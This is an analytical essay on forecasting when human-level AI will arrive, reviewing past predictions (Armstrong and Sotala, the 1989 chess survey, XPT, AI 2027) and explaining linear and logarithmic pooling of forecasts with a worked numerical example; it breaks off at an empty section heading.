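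In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The usual explanation is that companies train AI by rewarding success, which works well when a computer can confirm success immediately and badly when confirmation takes months or depends on taste. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but don't assume that automating AI research will end in superintelligence.

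According to its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, a normal part of its own work, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). These are only two tasks, but the first is the kind of work that a SAR would have to do better than the best human researchers, perhaps within a year.

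Those who expect a SAR in 2027 can reply that AI research is easier to check than most open-ended work. A researcher can test a new training method on a small model and see within days whether the score improves, so a company can train AI on the results of its own experiments. Weak judgment may also matter less when AI can try a hundred ideas for every one a person would have picked, as long as there is enough computing power to test them.

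This reply is fairly strong for a SAR, but it doesn't apply to law, management or medicine, where nobody can run a hundred trials overnight. The forecast for TED-AI depends on how quickly AI researchers could overcome that limit. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR an 80% chance of arriving in 2027. To give TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, the forecaster must also think that, if a SAR does arrive in 2027, TED-AI has a 62.5% chance of following in the few months left in the year. Another forecaster who agrees on the 80% but gives the second step a 12.5% chance ends up with a 10% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

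## How earlier forecasts turned out

Because human-level AI has not arrived, every forecast of its arrival date either has proved too early or is still open. A forecast of 1990 was too early, but we can't know whether 2090 is too late until human-level AI arrives. Forecasts of smaller steps, such as test scores, can turn out too early or too late, and in recent years most of the wrong ones have been too late.

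### Predictions since 1950

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the date by which the forecaster gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving if there was one, the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the median answer if the source was a survey. If someone had predicted only a somewhat weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

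The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a follow-up by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), gives a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding predictions beyond 2100. But many forecasters thought AI was about twenty years away, whenever they were writing. Of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected, 21 of the 62 they attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong in mid-career.

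Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and exactly 62 entries were marked "expert authority". The supposed non-experts therefore included AI researchers who had given arguments instead of relying on intuition. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two authors about what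 the data meant.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, which contains 65 predictions without duplicates or survey results. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though the groups are small (13 and 16 people). The difference could reflect knowledge or enthusiasm, and we can't tell which from these data. Public statements also give dates roughly ten years earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with exciting views are more eager to announce them.

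A second argument in the original analysis has a subtler flaw. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were distributed much like those of the whole collection. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that predictions with short horizons fail first, so they should be overrepresented among the failures. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, a third of forecasters said ten years, a third said twenty and a third said thirty. By 2012, six of the twelve combinations of starting year and time horizon have failed, and ten-year predictions make up half of those failures but only a third of the total. If the failures match the total, as Armstrong and Sotala found, people's forecasting habits must have changed.

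Comparing old and new predictions directly avoids this problem. Predictions from before and after 2000 have similar distributions. The six from before 1980 all put human-level AI less than 30 years away. Since 30 years is the median for the collection, this would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The earliest public forecasters seem to have been unusually optimistic, although the researchers in Donald Michie's 1972 survey were not. The largest group of them chose "more than 50 years", which has proved correct.

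People who keep predicting human-level AI in twenty years may still be considering the evidence, because anyone who believes in a constant hazard rate of 3.5% a year will always have a median twenty years away. The typical prediction in the collection has not failed either, since the median date in the original data was 2030 and twenty years from 2012 is 2032.

The early failures are a useful warning against relying on credentials. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop thought ten people could make a significant advance in a summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this would have looked like the most reliable forecast at the time, because the organisers included some of the most accomplished people in computing and had divided the problem up sensibly. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no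 background in AI, compared the field to alchemy. He correctly predicted that the optimism would fade and that good chess programs were a long way off.

### The 1989 chess survey

Chess forecasts are easier to judge because the milestone was precise and has since been reached. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion, and MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* gives the 43 answers. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

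| Predicted year | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | 13 |
| 1997 | 1 |
| 1998–2009 | 17 |
| 2010–2056 | 11 |
| Never | 1 |

Only one of the 43 answers was right, although the people who gave them knew chess programs well and the event was only eight years away. More than twice as many were too late as too early. The forecasters did better as a group. The median answer, the 22nd, falls between 1998 and 2009, and the true date is about a third of the way up the list. A forecaster who had treated the answers as a distribution would not have been very surprised when the event happened in 1997.

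Extending a trend worked better than asking people. Chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades, and Kurzweil's 1990 extrapolation of when one would beat the world champion was almost exactly right. He had a great advantage over anyone who tries this for human-level AI, because chess programs and the world champion are rated on the same scale, so he could see how far the programs still had to go.

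Forecasters did much worse at predicting what beating the chess champion would mean for AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Programs passed that level decades ago, using methods that were of little use for anything else.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 is a better test of present-day forecasters, because its participants gave probabilities for outcomes that others could later check. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that the tournament's 169 participants gave to the AI results that occurred.

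| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. How much further depends on how closely the four results were linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500, which favours the experts by a factor of about 65. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for superforecasters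 and 8.6% for experts, a factor of less than four. The lower factor is probably closer to the truth, because all four results came from the same advance in language models.

The experts' lead may also come partly from a general optimism about technology. In the same tournament, climate experts expected the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts did so by more. Across all the questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

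Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules were well suited to the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts made them much more accurate, but there was no evidence that even the median was more accurate than extending the trend.

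Forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament, which offered cash rewards, also underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers about seven years later, and on the broadest count the researchers had got the pace about right.

The clearest counterexample is a survey in which 421 people forecast, around the start of 2025, what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

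| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Most of them expected human-level AI soon, which may have helped them avoid the usual error, and they were forecasting only one year ahead. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

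### Forecasts that keep moving

Revisions can also reveal errors in a forecast. Someone who makes full use of the evidence should not be able to predict whether their next revision will be earlier or later, because if they could, they would revise the forecast now. The HLMI date in the surveys by Grace and colleagues moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. This could have been a reasonable response to surprising news, but it suggests that few researchers in 2022 had given much weight to progress as fast as what followed.

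Forecasts have moved later as well as earlier. Eli Lifland's median for TED-AI was 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. It then moved to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*. The reasons included corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again, and Lifland and his colleagues gave TED-AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028.

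### Todd's comparison

Todd found that over the eighteen months to October 2026, company leaders were slightly too optimistic about AI progress and most other groups were too pessimistic. Superforecasters and the public were further off than AI experts. When a leader expected something within six months, it usually took between six and eighteen months.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
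| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
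| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the first two rows were higher than most people's. The last forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, and it was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Mathematicians also have trouble judging how hard unsolved problems are. In the 1920s David Hilbert expected to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, thought some younger listeners would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and thought nobody present would see a proof that √2 to the power √2 is transcendental. Rodion Kuzmin proved the transcendence result a few years later, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem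 in 1994, when the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved.

Todd blames two other mistakes for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when they tend to follow an S-shaped curve. At the low end of that curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

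The forecasts of METR's time horizon show the first mistake especially well. In spring 2026, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long it would be by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The experts' answer implies about 1.2 doublings in eight months, or one every seven months, which is the old trend. Todd reports that AI passed three hours in April, so these forecasts were nearly out of date when the panel made them.

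The same panel also forecast when AI would reach an eight-hour horizon. The median expert expected it by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. GPT-6 Astra had probably reached it by November 2026. The superforecasters were closer than the experts here, so Todd's ranking of the two groups does not hold for every question.

Todd's comparison covers a short period and mostly concerns benchmarks and revenue, where AI did well. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. The verdict on company leaders is a rule of thumb, since few of them gave scorable probabilities.

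Some enthusiasts expected results too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Victor Taelin, who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that AI would match his own ability to prove theorems in a proof assistant by the end of 2025. It also lists Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Both predictions count as false, but McLau's date was only about nine months before OpenAI's result, while the median researcher's was decades after it. Scoring forecasters by their distance from the true date would show this difference, which a yes-or-no score on the deadline hides.

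### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numerical predictions in their scenario, *AI 2027*, with actual progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives each prediction a pace, where 100% means that progress kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it took twice as long. In February they estimated the overall pace at about 65%. By July, a preliminary analysis with more data raised the estimate to about 75%.

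The results behind the average varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. The scenario had the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5%. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the baseline. The higher figure compares it with a typical run of the authors' model at the speed of the scenario, and the lower one with the curve they had published, which contained an error.

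The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging all the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. They had reasons for preferring the first method, but they were grading their own work. When Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to check Kurzweil's old predictions, they found the predictions surprisingly good but his own assessment of them very inaccurate.

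The scenario starts in April 2025 and has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition would happen 32 to 49 months after the start, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen 28 to 43 months after the start, from August 2027 to November 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to drop because growth in computing and staff would slow. Allowing for that moved the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

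Progress was likely to be slower than in *AI 2027*, because the scenario followed its authors' most likely dates, which were earlier than their median dates. This evidence suggests that the scenario was too fast, but much closer than forecasts that had AI reaching the same results years later.

By November 2026 the same group had erred in the other direction. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even so, it gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues later derived from METR's report. In February the group had judged that the speed-up from AI was behind the scenario, but nine months later it was ahead.

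Anyone who makes enough forecasts will sometimes see a 4% event happen. But this one concerned the quantity that most affects the model's later dates, so it should count for more than a missed benchmark. Suppose someone had been 90% confident in the August model and 10% confident in a rival model in which such a speed-up had a 40% chance. If the speed-up is real, their confidence in the August model should fall to about 47%. METR's estimate is uncertain, so the fall should be smaller, but still large.

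### From an early benchmark to an early arrival

AI can reach a benchmark early because progress is faster than people thought, or because the benchmark was easier than it looked, as happened with chess. Faster progress means human-level AI is closer, but an easier benchmark barely changes the expected date.

Suppose that in 2022 two forecasters both expect AI to master some test in 2030, but one expects human-level AI three years after that and the other expects it twenty years after. AI masters the test in 2026. If this happened because progress has been twice as fast as they expected, and that speed continues, the first forecaster should now expect human-level AI in the middle of 2027 and the second in 2036. If the test was just easier than they expected, they can keep their original dates of 2033 and 2050. Either way, the result doesn't help anyone decide which forecaster was right about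 the time between the test and human-level AI.

In the survey of 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. Epoch AI points out that people who expect human-level AI to take decades need not expect slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks leave out much of what matters. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was also almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about the risks of the coming century.

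AI revenue has exceeded forecasts, which suggests that AI has become useful faster than even many enthusiasts expected. This evidence is harder to dismiss than test results, because customers don't pay for high scores. But revenue can grow quickly while AI helps with only a limited range of work, and human-level AI would have to do nearly all work.

The XPT question on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists is close to a direct test of forecasts of AGI's arrival date. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he does not, the result will be only weak evidence that the superforecasters were better, since they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

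## Combining the parts and updating the result

The methods described so far give very different dates. Trends in AI abilities suggest that human-level AI could arrive within a few years, the median expert on the 2026 panel expects it around the 2050s, and Laplace's rule gives a median of the end of 2097. A forecaster who takes all three seriously needs a rule for pooling their distributions into one and a way to revise the result as years pass.

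### Averaging probabilities or their logarithms

*Linear pooling* averages the probabilities. If three experts give an event probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, the equally weighted pool gives it 50%. In general,

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

where the weights w are fixed and add up to 1. The weights have to be the same for every event, because otherwise the pooled probabilities may not add up properly. A forecaster therefore can't trust trends for the next five years and surveys for the years after that just by changing the weights from date to date.

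*Logarithmic pooling* averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the result so that the total is 1. This is the same as multiplying the densities together, each raised to the power of its weight:

f(t) = c × f₁(t)^w₁ × f₂(t)^w₂ × … × fₙ(t)^wₙ

An extreme opinion moves the logarithmic pool much more than the linear pool. In an example from Adamczewski, one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The linear pool is 5.5% and the logarithmic pool is 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the linear pool falls only to 5.05%, but the logarithmic pool falls to 1.0%.

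Linear pooling keeps every expert's tails. If someone with a fifth of the weight gives a 50% chance that human-level AI is more than seventy years away, the pool gives it at least 10%, however confident everyone else is that it will come sooner. In a logarithmic pool, one person who gives a date zero probability rules it out for the whole group. Adamczewski could not use the logarithmic rule on the survey of AI researchers because many had answered 0% or 100%. Capping the extreme answers avoids the problem, but the result depends heavily on the cap. With answers capped at 10% and 90%, the logarithmic rule gives about the same result as the ordinary average of the researchers' forecasts.

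Logarithmic pooling can also give different answers depending on how the forecaster divides up time. Suppose one expert gives arrival a 10% chance in the 2030s and 40% in the 2040s, and another gives 40% and 10%. Both give a 50% chance of arrival in the two decades together, so pooling that single probability gives 50%. Pooling the decades separately and then adding the results gives 44%. Linear pooling gives 50% either way.

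The logarithmic rule has a different advantage. New evidence has the same effect whether the experts take it into account before pooling or the forecaster applies it to the pool afterwards. Linear pooling with fixed weights lacks this property. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can have both advantages. Some statisticians reply that a pool is not any one person's belief and so need not behave like one, but this is little help to a forecaster who wants to adopt the pooled distribution and act on it.

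### When each rule is appropriate

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the right pooling rule depends on why people disagree. If they all have the same information and interpret it differently, logarithmic pooling is a reasonable choice. If each has separate information, any average understates what their combined evidence supports. Suppose several experts each start with a low probability and independently find evidence that raises it to 90%. Their combined evidence should raise it above 90%, which requires multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them. Dietrich and List think linear pooling is defensible as a fair compromise between people, but not as the best use of their information.

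The case for linear pooling is stronger when it combines rival models. As with the survey respondents, if exactly one model is right and each weight is the probability that its model is right, the linear pool is the probability of arrival.

In their 2023 review for Epoch AI, Wynroe and colleagues used linear pooling for models and logarithmic pooling of the odds for people's judgments.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
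|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, pooled linearly | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| Five judgments, pooled logarithmically | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

The result for the models depended on the weights and even more on the pooling rule. Epoch AI's staff disagreed widely about the weights, giving Cotra's biological anchors anything from 14% to 83%. For the judgments, the choice of rule hardly matters because the five forecasts were already similar. Pooling them linearly gives a 57% chance of arrival by 2050, the same as the published figure, and 85% by 2100, compared with the published 88%. One of the five models was Sandberg's model of brain emulation, with a weight of 3%. Assuming emulation does not come first means removing this model and rescaling the other weights.

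Another option is to average the dates at each percentile. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, compare this with linear pooling for forecasts of epidemics. Averaging dates makes sense if the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same distribution, so that the differences between them are errors to be cancelled out. Linear pooling makes sense if each forecast describes a different possible future. The variance of a linear pool has two parts:

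σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The variance of the linear pool is the average variance within the forecasts plus the variance between their means. If the forecasts differ but each is well calibrated, the pool is too wide. If they are overconfident, the extra width can make the pool better calibrated than any of them.

Linear pooling is the better choice for human-level AI because people disagree about whether AI abilities will keep growing quickly all the way to human level. A date halfway between the trend forecasts and the expert forecasts may be unlikely under both.

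### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasters read one another's work, so two forecasts that agree may rest on the same evidence. Suppose the chance of arrival within ten years starts at 10%, and a piece of evidence that is three times as likely if AI will arrive by then as if it won't raises the chance to 25%. If two experts both report 25%, the combined probability should be 50% if each found a separate, independent piece of such evidence, but 25% if both read the same paper. A linear pool gives 25% in either case, so it avoids counting shared evidence twice but misses the added support from independent evidence.

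Shared evidence can still distort a linear pool through the weights. If five forecasts extend the same trend and a sixth does not, equal weights give the trend five sixths of the total. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that changing the weights does not fully solve this, because any weight given to a forecast applies to both the shared and the private information behind it.

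Adding forecasters improves the average less when their errors are correlated. The benchmark case in *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) assumes that all forecasts have equally large errors and that every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The average of n such forecasts is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about two.

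There is good evidence that forecasts of human-level AI overlap in this way. In *Deference on AI timelines*, a survey of 91 forum users in October 2022, respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra as the people whose views they relied on. The survey's organisers also counted Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano as a single cluster because their assumptions were so similar. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical even of the forum. Epoch AI's review has the same overlap. One of its lists includes Cotra's model, and the other includes her personal forecast, which she derived from that model. The review kept the lists separate, but merging them would count her model twice.

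The simplest remedy is to group forecasts that share evidence before choosing weights. For example, the seven methods behind the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues share most of their evidence, so they should count as one component. Some overlap will remain, because the experts on a panel have also seen the trends. But the 2026 panel made its AGI forecasts in the spring, so they cannot reflect METR's November report.

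### A worked example

The following distribution illustrates the method and is not a forecast. It counts years from the start of 2027 and pools three components linearly.

| Component | Weight | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.4 | Log-normal, median 3 years, log standard deviation 0.8 |
| Expert | 0.4 | 80% chance of arrival; if it arrives, log-normal, median 24 years, log standard deviation 0.81 |
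| Ignorance prior | 0.2 | m / (71 + m), from Laplace's rule |

The expert component roughly follows the 2026 panel and treats arrival after 2100 as "never". The trend component is a guess at what someone might conclude from the growth in AI abilities, and it gives only an 8% chance of arrival during 2027. The example assumes that all three components use the same definition of human-level AI, but real forecasts often use different ones.

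For a log-normal distribution, the probability of arrival within t years is Φ(ln(t / median) / s), where s is the log standard deviation and Φ is the CDF of the standard bell curve. After ten years, the trend component is at Φ(1.50), or 93.4%. The expert component is at 11.2% and the prior at 12.3%, so the pool is at

0.4 × 93.4% + 0.4 × 11.2% + 0.2 × 12.3% = 44.3%

| Years from the start of 2027 | Trend | Expert | Prior | Pool |
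|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.4% | 4% | 21% |
| 10 | 93% | 11% | 12% | 44% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 49% | 30% | 65% |
| 100 | 100% | 77% | 58% | 82% |
| Eventually | 100% | 80% | 100% | 92% |

For each percentile, the next table gives the date and each component's share of the pool's density at that date. The component with the largest share has the most influence on where the percentile falls. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

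| Percentile | Years | Date | Trend | Expert | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.7 | 2028 | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| 25th | 3.6 | 2030 | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| 50th | 13.8 | 2040 | 18% | 68% | 15% |
| 75th | 52 | 2079 | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 90th | 639 | About 2665 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The trend component determines the early percentiles, and the prior alone determines the 90th. By then the trend has contributed its maximum of 40 percentage points and the experts their maximum of 32. The remaining 18 must come from the prior, which can contribute at most 20, so the 90th percentile is the date when the prior itself reaches a 90% probability of arrival. That date is in the 27th century, but it is not a literal forecast. It means that the example gives about a 10% chance that human-level AI is extremely far off or will never arrive.

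Logarithmic pooling of the same components gives a 10th percentile of 3 years, a median of 9.4 and a 90th percentile of 29. The chance of waiting more than a century falls from 18% to less than 1%, because the trend component gives such a wait almost no probability. The chance that human-level AI never arrives falls to zero, because both the trend component and the prior give it zero probability.

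### How the weights change the median

| Trend | Expert | Prior | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.8 years | 171 years |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8.7 years | 286 years |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 13.8 years | 639 years |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 14.1 years | 462 years |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 19.5 years | None |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25 years | None |

Moving a tenth of the weight from the trend to the experts delays the median by nearly six years. The median is sensitive because it falls after most of the trend component's probability and before most of the experts'. The pooled probability rises by only about 1.3 percentage points a year there, so a change of one point in the CDF moves the median by about nine months. Near the 25th percentile, where the pooled probability rises by about six points a year, the same change would move the date by only two months.

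Moving weight from the experts to the prior hardly affects the median. It brings the 90th percentile forward, even though the prior is so pessimistic, because Laplace's rule makes eventual arrival certain, while the expert component leaves some chance that human-level AI never arrives. In the last two rows the chance of arrival never rises above 90%, so there is no 90th percentile.

The trend weight is therefore the most important to get right, and there is no agreed way to choose it. One participant in *broad timelines*, a forum discussion, gives full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years and doesn't think deferring to other experts changes this much. That person would presumably give the trend most of the weight. Someone who thinks the panel already accounted for most of the trend evidence would give it less, to avoid counting that evidence twice. Reducing the weight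 from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the median from late 2040 to mid-2046.

### Five years without arrival

Suppose human-level AI has not arrived by the start of 2032. Each component loses the probability it gave to arrival in the five years that have passed, and a component that gave those years a high probability should now count for less. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the weight in such a mixture as the probability that a model is correct given the data so far. The new weight is therefore proportional to the old weight times the probability that the component gave to non-arrival in those years.

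| Component | Old weight | Chance of no arrival in five years | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.4 | 26.2% | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| Expert | 0.4 | 97.9% | 0.392 | 0.57 |
| Prior | 0.2 | 93.4% | 0.187 | 0.27 |

The products add up to 0.683, which was the pool's probability of no arrival, and dividing each product by this total gives the new weights. Five years without arrival move the median from late 2040 to late 2057. The chance of arrival in the next ten years is now 29%, down from 44% at the start of 2027, and the chance of "never" has risen from 8% to 12%. A single year without arrival would move the median only to early 2042.

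A forecaster who updated each component but kept the old weights would get a median of late 2043, fourteen years too early. With the old weights, the trend component still has 40% of the total weight, and after five years without arrival it gives a median wait of only another 2.4 years. Linear pooling with fixed weights causes this error, and updating the weights as well removes it.

By 2032 the forecaster would also know how AI had developed. The trend component should lose more weight than calculated if abilities had stopped improving in 2028, and less if they had kept growing rapidly and AI were failing at only a few kinds of work. The calculation uses only the fact that human-level AI had not arrived, so it is a starting point for a fuller revision.

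### Why a bell curve reacts differently

Some forecasters give a single date and a margin of error, which suggests a normal distribution. Suppose someone's distribution is centred on the start of 2041, close to the median of the pool, with a standard deviation of five years. The table shows the chance that human-level AI arrives within five years of the start of each year listed, if it has not arrived by then.

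| No arrival by the start of | Normal distribution | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 41% | 14% |
| 2041 | 68% | 12% |
| 2046 | 86% | 11% |
| 2051 | 94% | 10% |

With the normal distribution, each year without human-level AI makes its arrival look closer. If it still hasn't arrived by 2051, ten years after the forecast's central date, the median remaining wait has fallen to 1.4 years. This happens because the distribution has a thin right tail, which gives very little probability to dates after 2051 and puts almost all of that in the first few years.

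A rising hazard rate is hard to defend for human-level AI, though it is sensible for a building under construction, where the remaining work is known and shrinks every year. With AI, a missed date is also evidence that the forecaster misjudged how much work was left. The forecaster cannot draw that conclusion using a single normal distribution, but with the pool they can lose confidence in one component and rely more on the others.

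Adding a chance of "never" to the normal distribution replaces one extreme result with another. If the forecaster gives "never" 10% and the normal distribution the remaining 90%, the probability of "never" rises to 41% by the start of 2046 and 83% by 2051 if human-level AI has not arrived by then. In the pooled distribution, it is only 20% in 2051, because the expert component and the prior both leave substantial probability for later dates.

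### Applying the emulation condition

The pool is a latent distribution, so calculating the chance that AI arrives before emulation also requires a distribution for emulation. The quartiles from Sandberg closely match a log-normal distribution with a median 38 years after 2026 and a log standard deviation of 0.51, multiplied by 0.8 because 20% of runs never succeed. If the arrival dates of AI and emulation are independent, combining this distribution with the pool gives the following result.

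| By the start of | AI has arrived, ignoring emulation | AI has arrived, and came first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 44% | 44% | Under 0.1 points |
| 2057 | 65% | 63% | 2 points |
| 2077 | 74% | 69% | 6 points |
| 2127 | 82% | 71% | 11 points |

The correction moves the median by only about a month, because emulation has very little chance of arriving before 2041. It matters much more for late dates. The chance that AI arrives first never rises above about 73%, so the distribution has no 90th percentile.

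Conditioning on AI arriving first has a much larger effect, lowering the median from 13.8 years to 6.5. The drop again comes from selection, since this reading discards the 27% of cases in which AI never arrives or emulation comes first.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, concludes that the likely dates for AGI and emulation barely overlap. Its author expects AGI within twenty years, and on that view the correction is negligible. The pool gives a 43% chance that human-level AI takes more than twenty years, so the overlap is larger. The overlap also grows with each year that AI does not arrive. After five years without either technology, requiring AI to come first would delay the median by about six years, from late 2057 to late 2063.

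## How wide the distribution should be

The example mixture's 80% range runs from 2028 to the 27th century. Its weights are only illustrative, and forecasters disagree about whether a real distribution should be nearly that wide. Some think nobody has grounds for a narrow distribution, while others think a very wide one ignores most of what people have learned about AI in the past few years.

### Muehlhauser's two limits

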